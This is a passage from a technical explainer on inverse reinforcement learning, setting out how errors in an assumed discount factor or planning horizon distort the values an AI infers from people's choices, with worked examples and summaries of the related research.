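The opposite mistake, assuming too short a horizon, can go unnoticed for a while. If the villagers value durability at 3 a year and look 50 years ahead, they build in stone. An AI that assumes they looked only five years ahead will infer a value of at least 20 a year. As long as it also plans five years ahead, it will make the same choice as the villagers when building another bridge at the same prices. But if it plans 50 years ahead using a value of 20, it will pay up to 1,000 extra for stone, when the villagers would pay at most 150. It will also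 pay up to 40 for a repair that lasts two years and is worth 6 to them.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of the cut-off, the builder adds up $v + \gamma v + \gamma^2 v + \dots$, which equals $v/(1-\gamma)$ if the stone bridge lasts indefinitely. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ therefore serves the same purpose as $H$.

| Years ahead, $H$ | Equivalent discount factor | Stone implies | Timber implies |
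|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | $v$ above 20 | $v$ below 20 |
| 20 | 0.95 | $v$ above 5 | $v$ below 5 |
| 50 | 0.98 | $v$ above 2 | $v$ below 2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | $v$ above 1 | $v$ below 1 |

The same error in $\gamma$ matters much more when people are patient. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.80 to 0.81 only lowers the threshold from 20 to 19, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the threshold. The effect is smaller if the bridge has a limited life. If it lasts 100 years, raising $\gamma$ from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the threshold from about 2.3 to 1.6.

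In this example, a small error in the horizon causes only a small error in the inferred value. But Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct results in general. A year earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they had proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor can't be sure of finding a reward function with exactly the right optimal policies, but had presumed that a nearly correct one would give nearly correct results.

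### Loans that don't affect behaviour

The proof relies on changes to a reward function that leave a person's behaviour unchanged. Such a change can work like a loan. Suppose Alice receives 9 points now and pays back 10 points a year later. If her discount factor is 0.9 per year, the repayment counts as a loss of 9 points today, so the loan has no net value to her. Attaching it to one of her options doesn't change how likely she is to choose that option.

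The general version is called potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Entering a state with a high potential brings a bonus, and leaving it brings a penalty that is slightly larger, to make up for the delay. Over a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, nearly everything cancels:

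$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the last state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every path Alice could take from where she started, so it doesn't change how she ranks them. Nobody can tell from her behaviour whether her reward function is $R$ or $R'$, however long they watch her.

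This is harmless if the AI knows Alice's discount factor and uses the same one when it acts for her in the same environment, because the same actions are then best under both reward functions. It becomes a problem when a second discount factor is involved, because a loan worth nothing at one discount factor has a nonzero value at any other.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this with three states: a start, a finish and a stop in between. Suppose that going directly from start to finish earns a reward of 1, while the detour through the stop earns 0 on its first step and 1.2 on its second. Adding $0.9x$ to the detour's first step and subtracting $x$ from its second leaves its total discounted reward unchanged for someone with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the result for $x = 10$.

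| Reward function | The detour pays | Detour's value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Detour's value at $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, then 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| With the loan | 9, then −8.8 | 1.08 | 0.64 |

The direct route is worth 1 in every case. At 0.9, the detour is worth more than the direct route, by the same amount under both reward functions. At 0.95, the detour is worth more than the direct route under the original reward function but less under the one with the loan.

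The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the loan must be to reverse the choice. At 0.901, the choice reverses once $x$ is above about 81, and at 0.9001 once it is above about 801. If the loan can be any size, even a tiny error can reverse the choice.

### The theorem

Skalse and Abate need a distance between reward functions to measure how wrong an inferred one is. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two lead to different choices. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but never changes which choice is best, while flipping the sign of a tiny reward barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of choices.

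They use a STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"), which ignores differences that have no effect on how a reward function ranks policies. The calculation starts with all the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. It keeps the smallest of these and rescales it to length 1. If $s(R)$ is the result, the distance is

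$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert$$

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Every reward function that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from one that ranks all policies equally, so a guarantee that an AI will get within 0.5 of the true reward function is very weak. The distance also depends on the discount factor. The two reward functions in the table are 0 apart at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 apart at $\gamma = 0.95$.

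The theorem covers behavioural models that potential shaping doesn't affect, including perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, in which people get a bonus for being unpredictable. Skalse and Abate expect it to cover nearly any model with an ordinary discount factor. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the learner can't guarantee that the inferred reward function will be within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. The only condition on the environment is that people's actions sometimes affect what happens next.

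For the proof, suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9, while the learner and the distance measure both use 0.95. One reward function consists only of a loan that is worthless at 0.9, and a second is its exact opposite, with Alice lending instead of borrowing. Alice is indifferent to both the borrowing and the lending, so she behaves identically under the two reward functions. At 0.95, however, they are as far apart as two reward functions can be. Because the learner sees the same behaviour in both cases, it infers the same reward function, which must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

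Using Alice's own 0.9 for the distances doesn't help. Some loans are worthless at the learner's 0.95 but not at 0.9, and the learner can't choose between reward functions that differ only by such a loan.

This matters more because discount factors are hard to determine. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how much people discount the future vary quite widely. They also noted in 2023 that reinforcement learning researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

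### How worried to be

The theorem is a worst-case result, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. A longer paper by Skalse and Abate shows that the problem isn't limited to very strange people. Whatever Alice's true reward function is, another one fits her behaviour just as well but is very far from the truth at a different discount factor.

However, the theorem doesn't show that a learner would pick the bad one. In the example, the learner would have to infer that Alice gains 9 points on the first half of a detour and loses 8.8 on the second, when gains of 0 and 1.2 would explain her behaviour equally well. Any learner with a mild preference for small numbers would choose 0 and 1.2. To pick the bad one at a discount factor of 0.9001, it would have to infer gains and losses of hundreds of points on a trip worth about 1.

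Skalse and Abate argue that a preference of this kind isn't enough by itself, because Alice might have the odd reward function, and the learner would then miss it. It also isn't enough for her values to be simple if the learner can return complicated ones. But they agree that the results can change if both the true and inferred reward functions must come from a restricted set. It then matters that the set contains the true one.

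A limit on the size of the loans goes a long way. Suppose two reward functions are indistinguishable at a discount factor of $\gamma_1$, and the AI plans with $\gamma_2$. If no potential is larger than $M$ in either direction, then, apart from an amount that is the same for every path, the loans change the value of a path by at most

$$M\,\frac{|\gamma_1 - \gamma_2|}{1-\gamma_2} = M\left|\frac{H_2}{H_1} - 1\right|$$

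where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the equivalent horizons, $1/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $1/(1-\gamma_2)$. This is much closer to what happened with the bridge, since the possible damage is now proportional to the relative error in the horizon. Planning with 0.81 instead of 0.80 changes a path's value by at most about 5% of $M$. Planning with 0.99 instead of 0.98 can change it by the whole of $M$, because the horizon has doubled.

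The 2023 presumption was probably reasonable for people who plan a few steps ahead and have no enormous hidden gains and losses. It is much less safe for people who plan over decades, which is the case that matters for bridges and laws.

Skalse and Abate also cite some experimental evidence from Chan, Critch and Dragan that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model less wrong reduces them. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee.

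### Rewards that depend only on states

The theorem allows rewards to depend on the whole step: where Alice was, what she did and where she ended up. Skalse and Abate mention that its conclusion can be avoided by allowing a reward on only one step in the whole environment. The discount factor then stops affecting which policies are best. But this restriction excludes nearly everything people build, including a bridge that is useful every year.

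RLSP instead restricts rewards to depend only on the state. Whether this avoids the theorem depends on whether Alice can get out of repaying the loan.

Suppose Alice can reach her door through the garden and then the terrace, or through the hall and then the kitchen, and that she can't stop or turn back. Being in the garden is worth 0 to her, the terrace 1.2, the hall 1 and the kitchen 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the garden and subtracting 10 from the terrace leaves the total for each route unchanged, so she behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same adjustment makes the hall route better than the garden route. Attaching rewards to states doesn't prevent this, because everyone who enters the garden has to go on to the terrace.

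If Alice can stay in the garden, we can detect the loan from her behavior. Someone with the altered reward function would stay there all day, collecting 9 points at every step and never repaying them, which the real Alice doesn't do.

More generally, when rewards depend only on states, potential shaping can work only if all the states Alice could move to next have the same potential on average. In a predictable environment where she can always leave everything as it is, one of those next states is her current state, so every state she can reach must have the same potential as her current one. Shaping can then only add the same amount to every state's reward, which affects no choices, so the theorem's counterexamples do not arise.

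A quiet room is a bit like this, because Alice can stand still and nothing changes. An orchard keeps growing, so its owner can't choose to remain in the year they planted it, but they can cut down the saplings before they mature, and whether they do is some evidence about what they expect from the trees. State-only rewards therefore probably help most with small, static scenes, and less with things that change by themselves over the years.

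Avoiding the theorem also wouldn't make RLSP accurate. The theorem shows that even knowing exactly how Alice would act in every state isn't enough. RLSP is given only one state, and it misjudged Alice's view of batteries even with the correct horizon.

### Errors that do less harm

The Boltzmann rule's measure of reliability, $\beta$, is also hard to know. Skalse and Abate call it the temperature parameter and show that getting it wrong does not change the ranking of policies.

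Behaviour under the Boltzmann rule depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the values of the actions. In the earlier vase example, $\beta = 1$ and the losses are 3 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the detour. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ will infer losses of 1.5 points and 0.5 points. Both losses are half their true size, so the vase still matters three times as much as the detour.

An error in the assumed horizon distorts how much the AI thinks people care about lasting things compared with brief ones. If the villagers pay 30 for a one-day festival, the AI learns that the festival is worth at least 30 to them, whatever horizon it assumes. But what it infers about durability from their bridge differs by a factor of ten between $H = 5$ and $H = 50$.

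An error in the temperature $\beta$ is harmless only if the AI learns all of the rewards together. RLSP adds Alice's inferred reward to a reward that comes from her instructions. If $\beta$ is wrong, the inferred reward is too large or too small but the instruction reward is unaffected, so the balance between them shifts. Someone could correct for this by adjusting $\lambda$, the weight on the instruction reward, but they would have to know that it needed correcting.

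The Boltzmann model tolerates much more deviation from its assumptions if the goal is only to find the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that it then works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, however they choose. This isn't true of a learner that assumes people never make mistakes.

In theory, a wrong model of how the environment works is as damaging as a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for any of these landings, while another might give 2 points for each diagonal landing and subtract 1 for landing straight to the right. Both average 1 point per step right, so they can't be told apart from anyone's behaviour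 on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, stepping right would gain 1 point under the first function and lose 1 under the second.

They also prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a completely wrong reward function, because someone who very slightly likes a thing acts almost exactly like someone who very slightly dislikes it. Mistakes about things people barely care about usually don't matter. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't remove the problem, because adding a large reward and a later penalty that cancels it out makes the numbers big without changing the behaviour.

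### People who change their minds

So far, a year's delay has always reduced a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural scientists have found that people are usually more impatient about delays that are close. Hyperbolic discounting captures this by giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

With $k = 1$, delaying a reward from this year to next year halves its weight, while delaying it from the tenth year to the eleventh reduces its weight only from 1/11 to 1/12.

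A person who discounts like this can make a plan and then abandon it, although nothing has changed except the date. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

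$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once Alice has bought the membership, the exercise is no longer a step away, and the calculation changes:

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

She would now rather go home. The only discounting that never produces reversals like this is the ordinary exponential kind, with a constant $\gamma$.

A planning horizon of fixed length can also produce preference reversals if it moves forward with the person. Skalse and Abate call this bounded planning, where everything up to $n$ steps away counts fully and everything later is ignored. A builder who always looks five years ahead will prefer 10 points in five years to 100 points in six, because the 100 points are beyond the horizon. A year later, both are within it, and the builder prefers the 100. RLSP's Alice doesn't reverse her preferences this way, because her plan ends on a fixed date. So anyone designing a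 learner that assumes people "plan five years ahead" also needs to specify whether the five years end on a fixed date or keep moving.

Whether Alice buys a gym membership and uses it depends on how she deals with her own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent. A resolute Alice sticks to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naïve Alice makes the same plan without expecting to change her mind, so she buys the membership but then changes her mind and goes home. A sophisticated Alice knows that she wouldn't exercise, so she never buys it. They leave open which is closest to real people.

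All three Alices value the benefits of exercise at 30. Suppose a learner is given the costs but assumes ordinary discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under that assumption, joining and exercising is worthwhile if the benefits are worth more than about 19. The learner will correctly infer that the resolute Alice values them at more than 19, and wrongly infer that the sophisticated Alice values them at less. It can't explain the naïve Alice, who pays for a membership and gets nothing. If she does this too regularly for it to be a slip, the learner will have to give up its assumption about the cost and conclude that she enjoys buying gym memberships. A household robot that finds an unused exercise bike might make the same mistake.

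### What stays hidden when the discounting is known

A learner that is told exactly how Alice discounts the future, and that she is naïve about it, still can't determine what she values. Skalse and Abate prove that naïve and sophisticated agents each have their own version of potential shaping. For any reward function and any choice of potentials, there is another reward function that leads to exactly the same behaviour. This other function has no simple formula, as it does with ordinary discounting, but one can find it by working backwards from the end.

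In the gym example, these two reward functions are indistinguishable for a naïve Alice with $k = 1$:

| | Buying a membership | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Alice likes joining gyms | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under the first explanation, buying looks better than going home by 1 point, as calculated above. Under the second, it is also better by 1 point, because she enjoys joining and doesn't intend to exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worse than going home by 1 point under both. With $\beta = 1$, she therefore buys a membership about 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises about 27% of the time under either explanation, so more data won't help tell them apart.

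But an AI should help the two Alices in very different ways. Suppose it aims to do what Alice would choose if she discounted consistently, with $\gamma = 0.9$. For the Alice who wants to be fit, joining and exercising is worth 8.9 points, so the AI should encourage her to go to the gym. The Alice who likes joining gyms would be better off if the AI let her buy the membership and left her alone.

Skalse and Abate consider two ways of discounting that treat the first step of delay differently. They prove that in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, behaviour under one doesn't reveal enough to work out the best behaviour under the other. This result doesn't apply to two bounded planners who look five and 50 steps ahead, because both give full weight to a reward one step away. A weaker result shows that there is at least one environment in which the five-step planner's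 behaviour isn't enough to predict the 50-step planner's. That environment has to be long enough for something to happen after the fifth step.

These results cover a learner that knows how a person discounts and then plans differently. Skalse and Abate leave for later work the case where the learner is wrong about the form of discounting, for instance because it assumes a constant $\gamma$ when the person discounts hyperbolically. The gym example suggests that this mistake could have bad results, but one example doesn't show how often it would.

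The learner needs to see Alice make a different kind of choice, such as whether to buy a pill for 10 points that would make her fit immediately. She would usually buy it if she wants to be fit, and usually wouldn't if she likes joining gyms. Methods that try to estimate people's horizons along with their values depend on finding choices like this one, in which the rewards arrive at different times.

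## Whether the planning horizon can be learned from behaviour

An AI that sees a timber bridge can infer only that $vH$, the yearly value of durability times the planning horizon, is below 100. It can't tell whether the builder cares little about durability or doesn't look far ahead, because either would lead to a timber bridge.

Seeing more bridges doesn't necessarily reveal the planning horizon. Suppose the AI watches the village build hundreds of them at many prices, and the villagers always choose stone when it costs up to 50 extra, but never when it costs more. The AI then knows that $vH = 50$, but $v$ could be 10 with a horizon of five years, or 1 with a horizon of 50 years.

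The AI can learn more from a different kind of choice. If the villagers will pay up to 20 for a repair that lasts two years, and they look at least two years ahead, then a year of durability is worth $v = 10$ to them and their horizon $H$ must be five years. This works only if a year of durability is worth the same in both cases. If they pay extra for repairs because they like the local carpenter, the AI will overestimate $v$ and underestimate $H$.

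### Why any discount factor fits

Economists have worked on this problem for decades using dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a short list of options and each choice affects what happens later. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) credit Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that a person's choices can't reveal their discount factor unless something restricts their reward function. For every discount factor from 0 up to 1, some reward function fits the choices perfectly. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95, and estimate everything else.

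A made-up example shows why. Each spring Alice can plant a row of beans, and each autumn she can pick them if she planted them. Over many years, she plants in half the springs and picks in 95% of the autumns when there are beans. An observer uses the economists' version of the Boltzmann rule, with a reliability of 1.

The observer starts with autumn, when nothing comes later and the discount factor doesn't matter. Her picking rate implies that having beans in the garden is worth about 3 points to her. In spring she is as likely to plant as not, so planting must be worth nothing overall. If $c$ is the trouble of planting,

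$$-c + 3\gamma = 0$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, planting carries an effort penalty of 2.7 points for her. With a factor of 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 points. With a factor of 0, there is no penalty, and she chooses at random, planting half the time.

The general proof also works backwards from the last period. At each step, the observer works out how much of Alice's behaviour the discounted future explains, and attributes the rest to how much she likes or dislikes the action itself. Some amount of liking or disliking can always account for the remainder.

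### News about the future

To learn Alice's discount factor, the observer needs something that changes what she can expect later without changing how she feels about planting now. Economists use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that it doesn't change how she feels about planting now.

Suppose that in some springs the forecast gives an even chance of a frost that would kill the whole row. The beans are then worth 1.5 points on average instead of 3, but the digging is as much trouble as ever. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9, planting becomes 1.35 points less attractive, and she plants in about 21% of these springs. If it is 0.5, she plants in about 32%. If it is 0, she ignores the forecast and still plants in half of them. The observer can calculate

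$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in the log odds of planting}}{\text{change in the expected value of autumn}}$$

Abbring and Daljord collect several real cases of this kind. Households deciding whether to adopt green technology respond to regulations that will change their costs later. People buying games consoles care about games that aren't out yet, and students buying textbooks care about the resale price.

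Abbring and Daljord prove that one such piece of variation does not always determine the discount factor. Suppose Alice learns that she will gain 4 points next year and lose 4 points the year after. The news is worth $4\gamma - 4\gamma^2$ points to her today, where $\gamma$ is her discount factor. If her behaviour shows that this value is 0.64, $\gamma$ could be 0.2 or 0.8. At 0.2 she cares little about either year, while at 0.8 she cares about both but the loss offsets most of the gain.

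An exclusion restriction generally leaves a finite list of possible discount factors, provided that values very close to 1 are ruled out. In some problems only one value remains, including those where a choice ends the process or resets it, such as replacing an old machine. In other problems, a second piece of news with different timing can shorten the list, because the true discount factor has to fit both.

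The exclusion restriction can also be wrong. If Alice dislikes digging in cold springs, she will plant less when the forecast is bad even if she never thinks about autumn, and the observer will conclude that she is patient. The observer can sometimes detect a mistake like this from the data. If she planted *more* after a frost forecast, no discount factor between 0 and 1 would fit her behaviour. Without any exclusion restriction, the model could fit that behaviour and any other.

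The answer also depends on the Boltzmann rule. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the observer assumes almost nothing about how Alice's hidden reasons are distributed, every discount factor becomes possible again.

### Two kinds of impatience

A common model of people who favour the present multiplies all future payoffs by an extra factor, $b$, on top of the usual yearly discount factor, $\gamma$. The weights on this year, next year and the years after are then $1, b\gamma, b\gamma^2$ and so on. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for people who know they have this bias, two exclusion restrictions usually narrow $b$ and $\gamma$ down to a finite number of pairs.

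In practice, the data may still not be good enough to estimate $b$ and $\gamma$ separately. In simulations of a simple three-period model, only their product $b\gamma$ could be estimated precisely. This matters a lot for things that last. With $b = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, next year has a weight of 0.54, and swapping the two values gives the same weight. But ten years from now has a weight of about 0.21 with the original values and 0.005 with the swapped ones. An observer who has only watched Alice make short-term choices could easily be wrong about whether she would ever plant an orchard.

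Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for people who change their minds or who pay to limit their own future choices. If Alice locks her savings away for ten years at no extra interest, she gains nothing today, so a good explanation is that she cares about the distant future and doesn't trust herself to keep caring.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

So far the observer has known everything about how Alice plans except one or two numbers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how she plans at all. They call her behavioural model, including all her biases and mistakes, a "planner". The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

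Any reward function could then be Alice's, because for each one some planner would turn it into exactly what she does. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that three silly explanations are among the simplest:

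| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |

These are simple because a program can work out Alice's behaviour from the true explanation, then add a few lines to produce any row of the table. So each row is at most slightly more complex than the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the truth is probably much more complex than the rows, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Their example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, an effect that is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

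In the middle row, the planning horizon is one step. On this explanation, people planted orchards because they enjoyed digging each hole as they dug it, not for the fruit. It also explains Alice's response to the frost forecasts, since she might enjoy planting less after hearing one. Assuming the exclusion restriction rules out this explanation, but preferring simpler explanations does not.

Preferring simpler explanations isn't even enough to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If Alice walks around a vase, she may want it whole and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want it broken and be reliably terrible at getting what she wants. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it only adds one minus sign to her reward function and another to her planning.

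The claim that the true explanation is more complex is a conjecture, supported by reasonable but informal arguments. The results also require a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly. Finally, the shortest program that predicts Alice may work by calculating what she wants and how she would try to get it. In that case her values are somewhere in the program, and the difficulty is identifying which part they are.

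Still, the main conclusion seems right. An observer needs some assumptions about values or planning that don't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational.

### People who want the same thing

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that several people share a reward function and differ only in how far ahead they look. It uses this assumption to infer both the reward function and each person's discount factor.

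One of their proofs contains a formula that shows why a single person isn't enough. Suppose Alice's true discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\gamma$. The learner can still reproduce her behaviour exactly by using the reward function

$$r'(s) = r(s) + (\gamma^* - \gamma)\,V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value to Alice of everything that follows once she has reached state $s$. If the assumed discount factor is too low, the learner makes up for the missing future by adding some of it to the present.

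Suppose a sapling is worth nothing to Alice in itself, but the future it leads to is worth 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting a sapling is worth 9 points to her. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 values that future at only 5 points, so it concludes that she gets the other 4 from the sapling itself. The total is still 9, and the learner predicts everything she does. Rewards that depend only on states, like those in RLSP, don't prevent this mistake.

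Suppose the learner must also explain her brother Ben, who has the same reward function but a discount factor of 0.6. The sapling's future is worth only 3 points to him. To explain both siblings with one reward function, the learner would have to add 4 points to the sapling for Ben too, relative to bare ground, which has no future value for either of them. But it can add at most $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ points for Ben, even if it assumes that he ignores the future entirely. So it has to give up its assumption about Alice's discount factor.

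Yao and colleagues wrote two algorithms based on this idea. Each tries a discount factor for every person and searches for one reward function that explains everyone's behaviour. It then scores the result and uses the scores so far to choose the next set of discount factors.

One of the algorithms extends Ng and Russell's approach, which looks for a reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. The obvious way to extend this to several people is to maximise the sum of their margins. In the smallest test, with three people, this produced discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. Two people who behaved differently were given the same discount factor and the same reward function, which can fit their behaviour only if they were indifferent between the actions on which they differed. The improved version first finds the choices where the people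 can be told apart, then maximises the smallest margin among those choices.

The other algorithm is for people who choose with some randomness. A standard method looks for the explanation that makes the observed actions most likely, and gives later actions less weight according to the discount factor. If the discount factor is unknown, the method can improve its score by lowering the factor, which makes later actions count for less without explaining them any better. Yao and colleagues therefore fix the discount factors, find the best reward function for them, and check whether it reproduces the behaviour before trying another set.

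They tested both algorithms in three small environments, with three people in each. In one environment, people choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In another, they can risk walking along a cliff edge. The third has only four states. The table shows what the second algorithm inferred there, with the equivalent horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ for comparison.

| | True $\gamma$ | Inferred $\gamma$ | True horizon | Inferred horizon |
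|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least patient | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.4 steps | 2.1 steps |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.82 | 2 steps | 5.6 steps |
| Most patient | 0.95 | 0.98 | 20 steps | 50 steps |

The estimated horizons are in the right order, as they were in the other environments for both algorithms, but they are too long by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. They are accurate enough to tell who is more patient than whom, but not to work out how much a lasting thing is worth to anyone.

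The researchers also used each inferred reward function to plan in 100 altered versions of its environment, with new discount factors. The average loss was at most 4% of the achievable value in five of the six cases and 21% in the sixth, the one in the table.

In principle, three people were enough to determine everything. When Yao and colleagues tried discount factors in steps of 0.01, only the true ones allowed an exact fit. But the second algorithm accepts approximate fits, which many wrong discount factors also allow.

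With only two people in the four-state environment, every pair of different discount factors tested allowed an exact fit to the original behaviour. About 40% of the resulting reward functions lost more than half of the achievable value on new tasks.

The assumption of shared values is the weak point. Yao and colleagues mention doctors who differ in how quickly they take intensive-care patients off ventilators, and interpret a quick approach as a sign of a short horizon. But a doctor might also take patients off quickly because he or she more strongly dislikes the complications that ventilators cause. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both values and horizons differ, which is probably the normal one.

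### A short list of human failings

Another approach is to decide in advance which mistakes to allow for. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) allow for random errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and people may or may not foresee their own changes of mind. Given what somebody did, their model calculates the probabilities of many combinations of these with different preferences.

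Their examples involve a person walking through a small town to find lunch. In one, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. If she preferred doughnuts, she could have gone to a closer branch of the shop. Under the model, she set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation when she passed the doughnuts. This requires that she like the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

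In another example, Beth takes a long detour to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop. She may know that she would give in to temptation if she passed it, or she may have wanted noodles from a shop on the detour and not known it was closed.

To compare the model with human judges, Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the cafe. These people rated temptation as the best explanation for the first route and avoiding temptation as the best for the second. Another 71 people, who were not given that background, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. The model agreed with them about which three explanations were most plausible.

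In the final test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. A model that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

It's also not clear that human judges are the right standard. They may be good at guessing why somebody bought a doughnut, because they have often been in that position themselves, but they have much less experience guessing how far ahead a medieval town council was looking. Evans and colleagues say finding an alternative to human judgement is a priority.

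Some work infers planning depth directly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a model by Hula and colleagues in which players of simple economic games infer how far ahead their opponents plan and how impulsive they are. This is much easier in a game with known rules and payoffs, because the observer already knows most of what the players want.

### When a wrong horizon predicts better

All these methods try to find the true horizon, but *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) argues that a learner with little data may do better with a shorter one.

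Their explanation is overfitting. With a long horizon, a learner can find reward functions that produce many different patterns of behaviour. Some of these patterns will match a few demonstrations by coincidence and be wrong everywhere else. A short horizon allows fewer patterns, so fewer match by coincidence, but it also prevents the learner from explaining behaviour that depends on the distant future.

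They put this into a bound on how much worse the learner's policy is than the expert's, judged by the expert's own rewards and discount factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

$\gamma_0$ is the true discount factor, $\hat\gamma$ is the one the learner uses, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $N$ is the number of demonstrated actions. $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for some permitted reward function. The left-hand term is the loss from overfitting, which grows with $\hat\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The right-hand term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference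 between the two equivalent horizons, $1/(1-\gamma_0)$ and $1/(1-\hat\gamma)$, so it is zero when the learner uses the true discount factor.

The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a horizon. If $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, the largest possible loss is $100R_{\max}$. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound never falls below about $99R_{\max}$, even if we count only one policy. The derivation in the appendix also conflicts with the theorem, because its overfitting term grows with $N$ instead of shrinking. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

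There were four tasks, with ten randomly generated environments for each:

| Task | Grid | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 point at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 point at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 points or 1 point at objects, depending on their colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 point, 0 or −1, depending on which colours are nearby |

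The researchers gave two standard IRL methods varying amounts of data and counted the states in which the learner chose a different action from the expert. The expert's discount factor was 0.99 for one method, and its horizon was 20 steps for the other, which uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor. In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the horizon with the fewest mismatches was shorter than the expert's.

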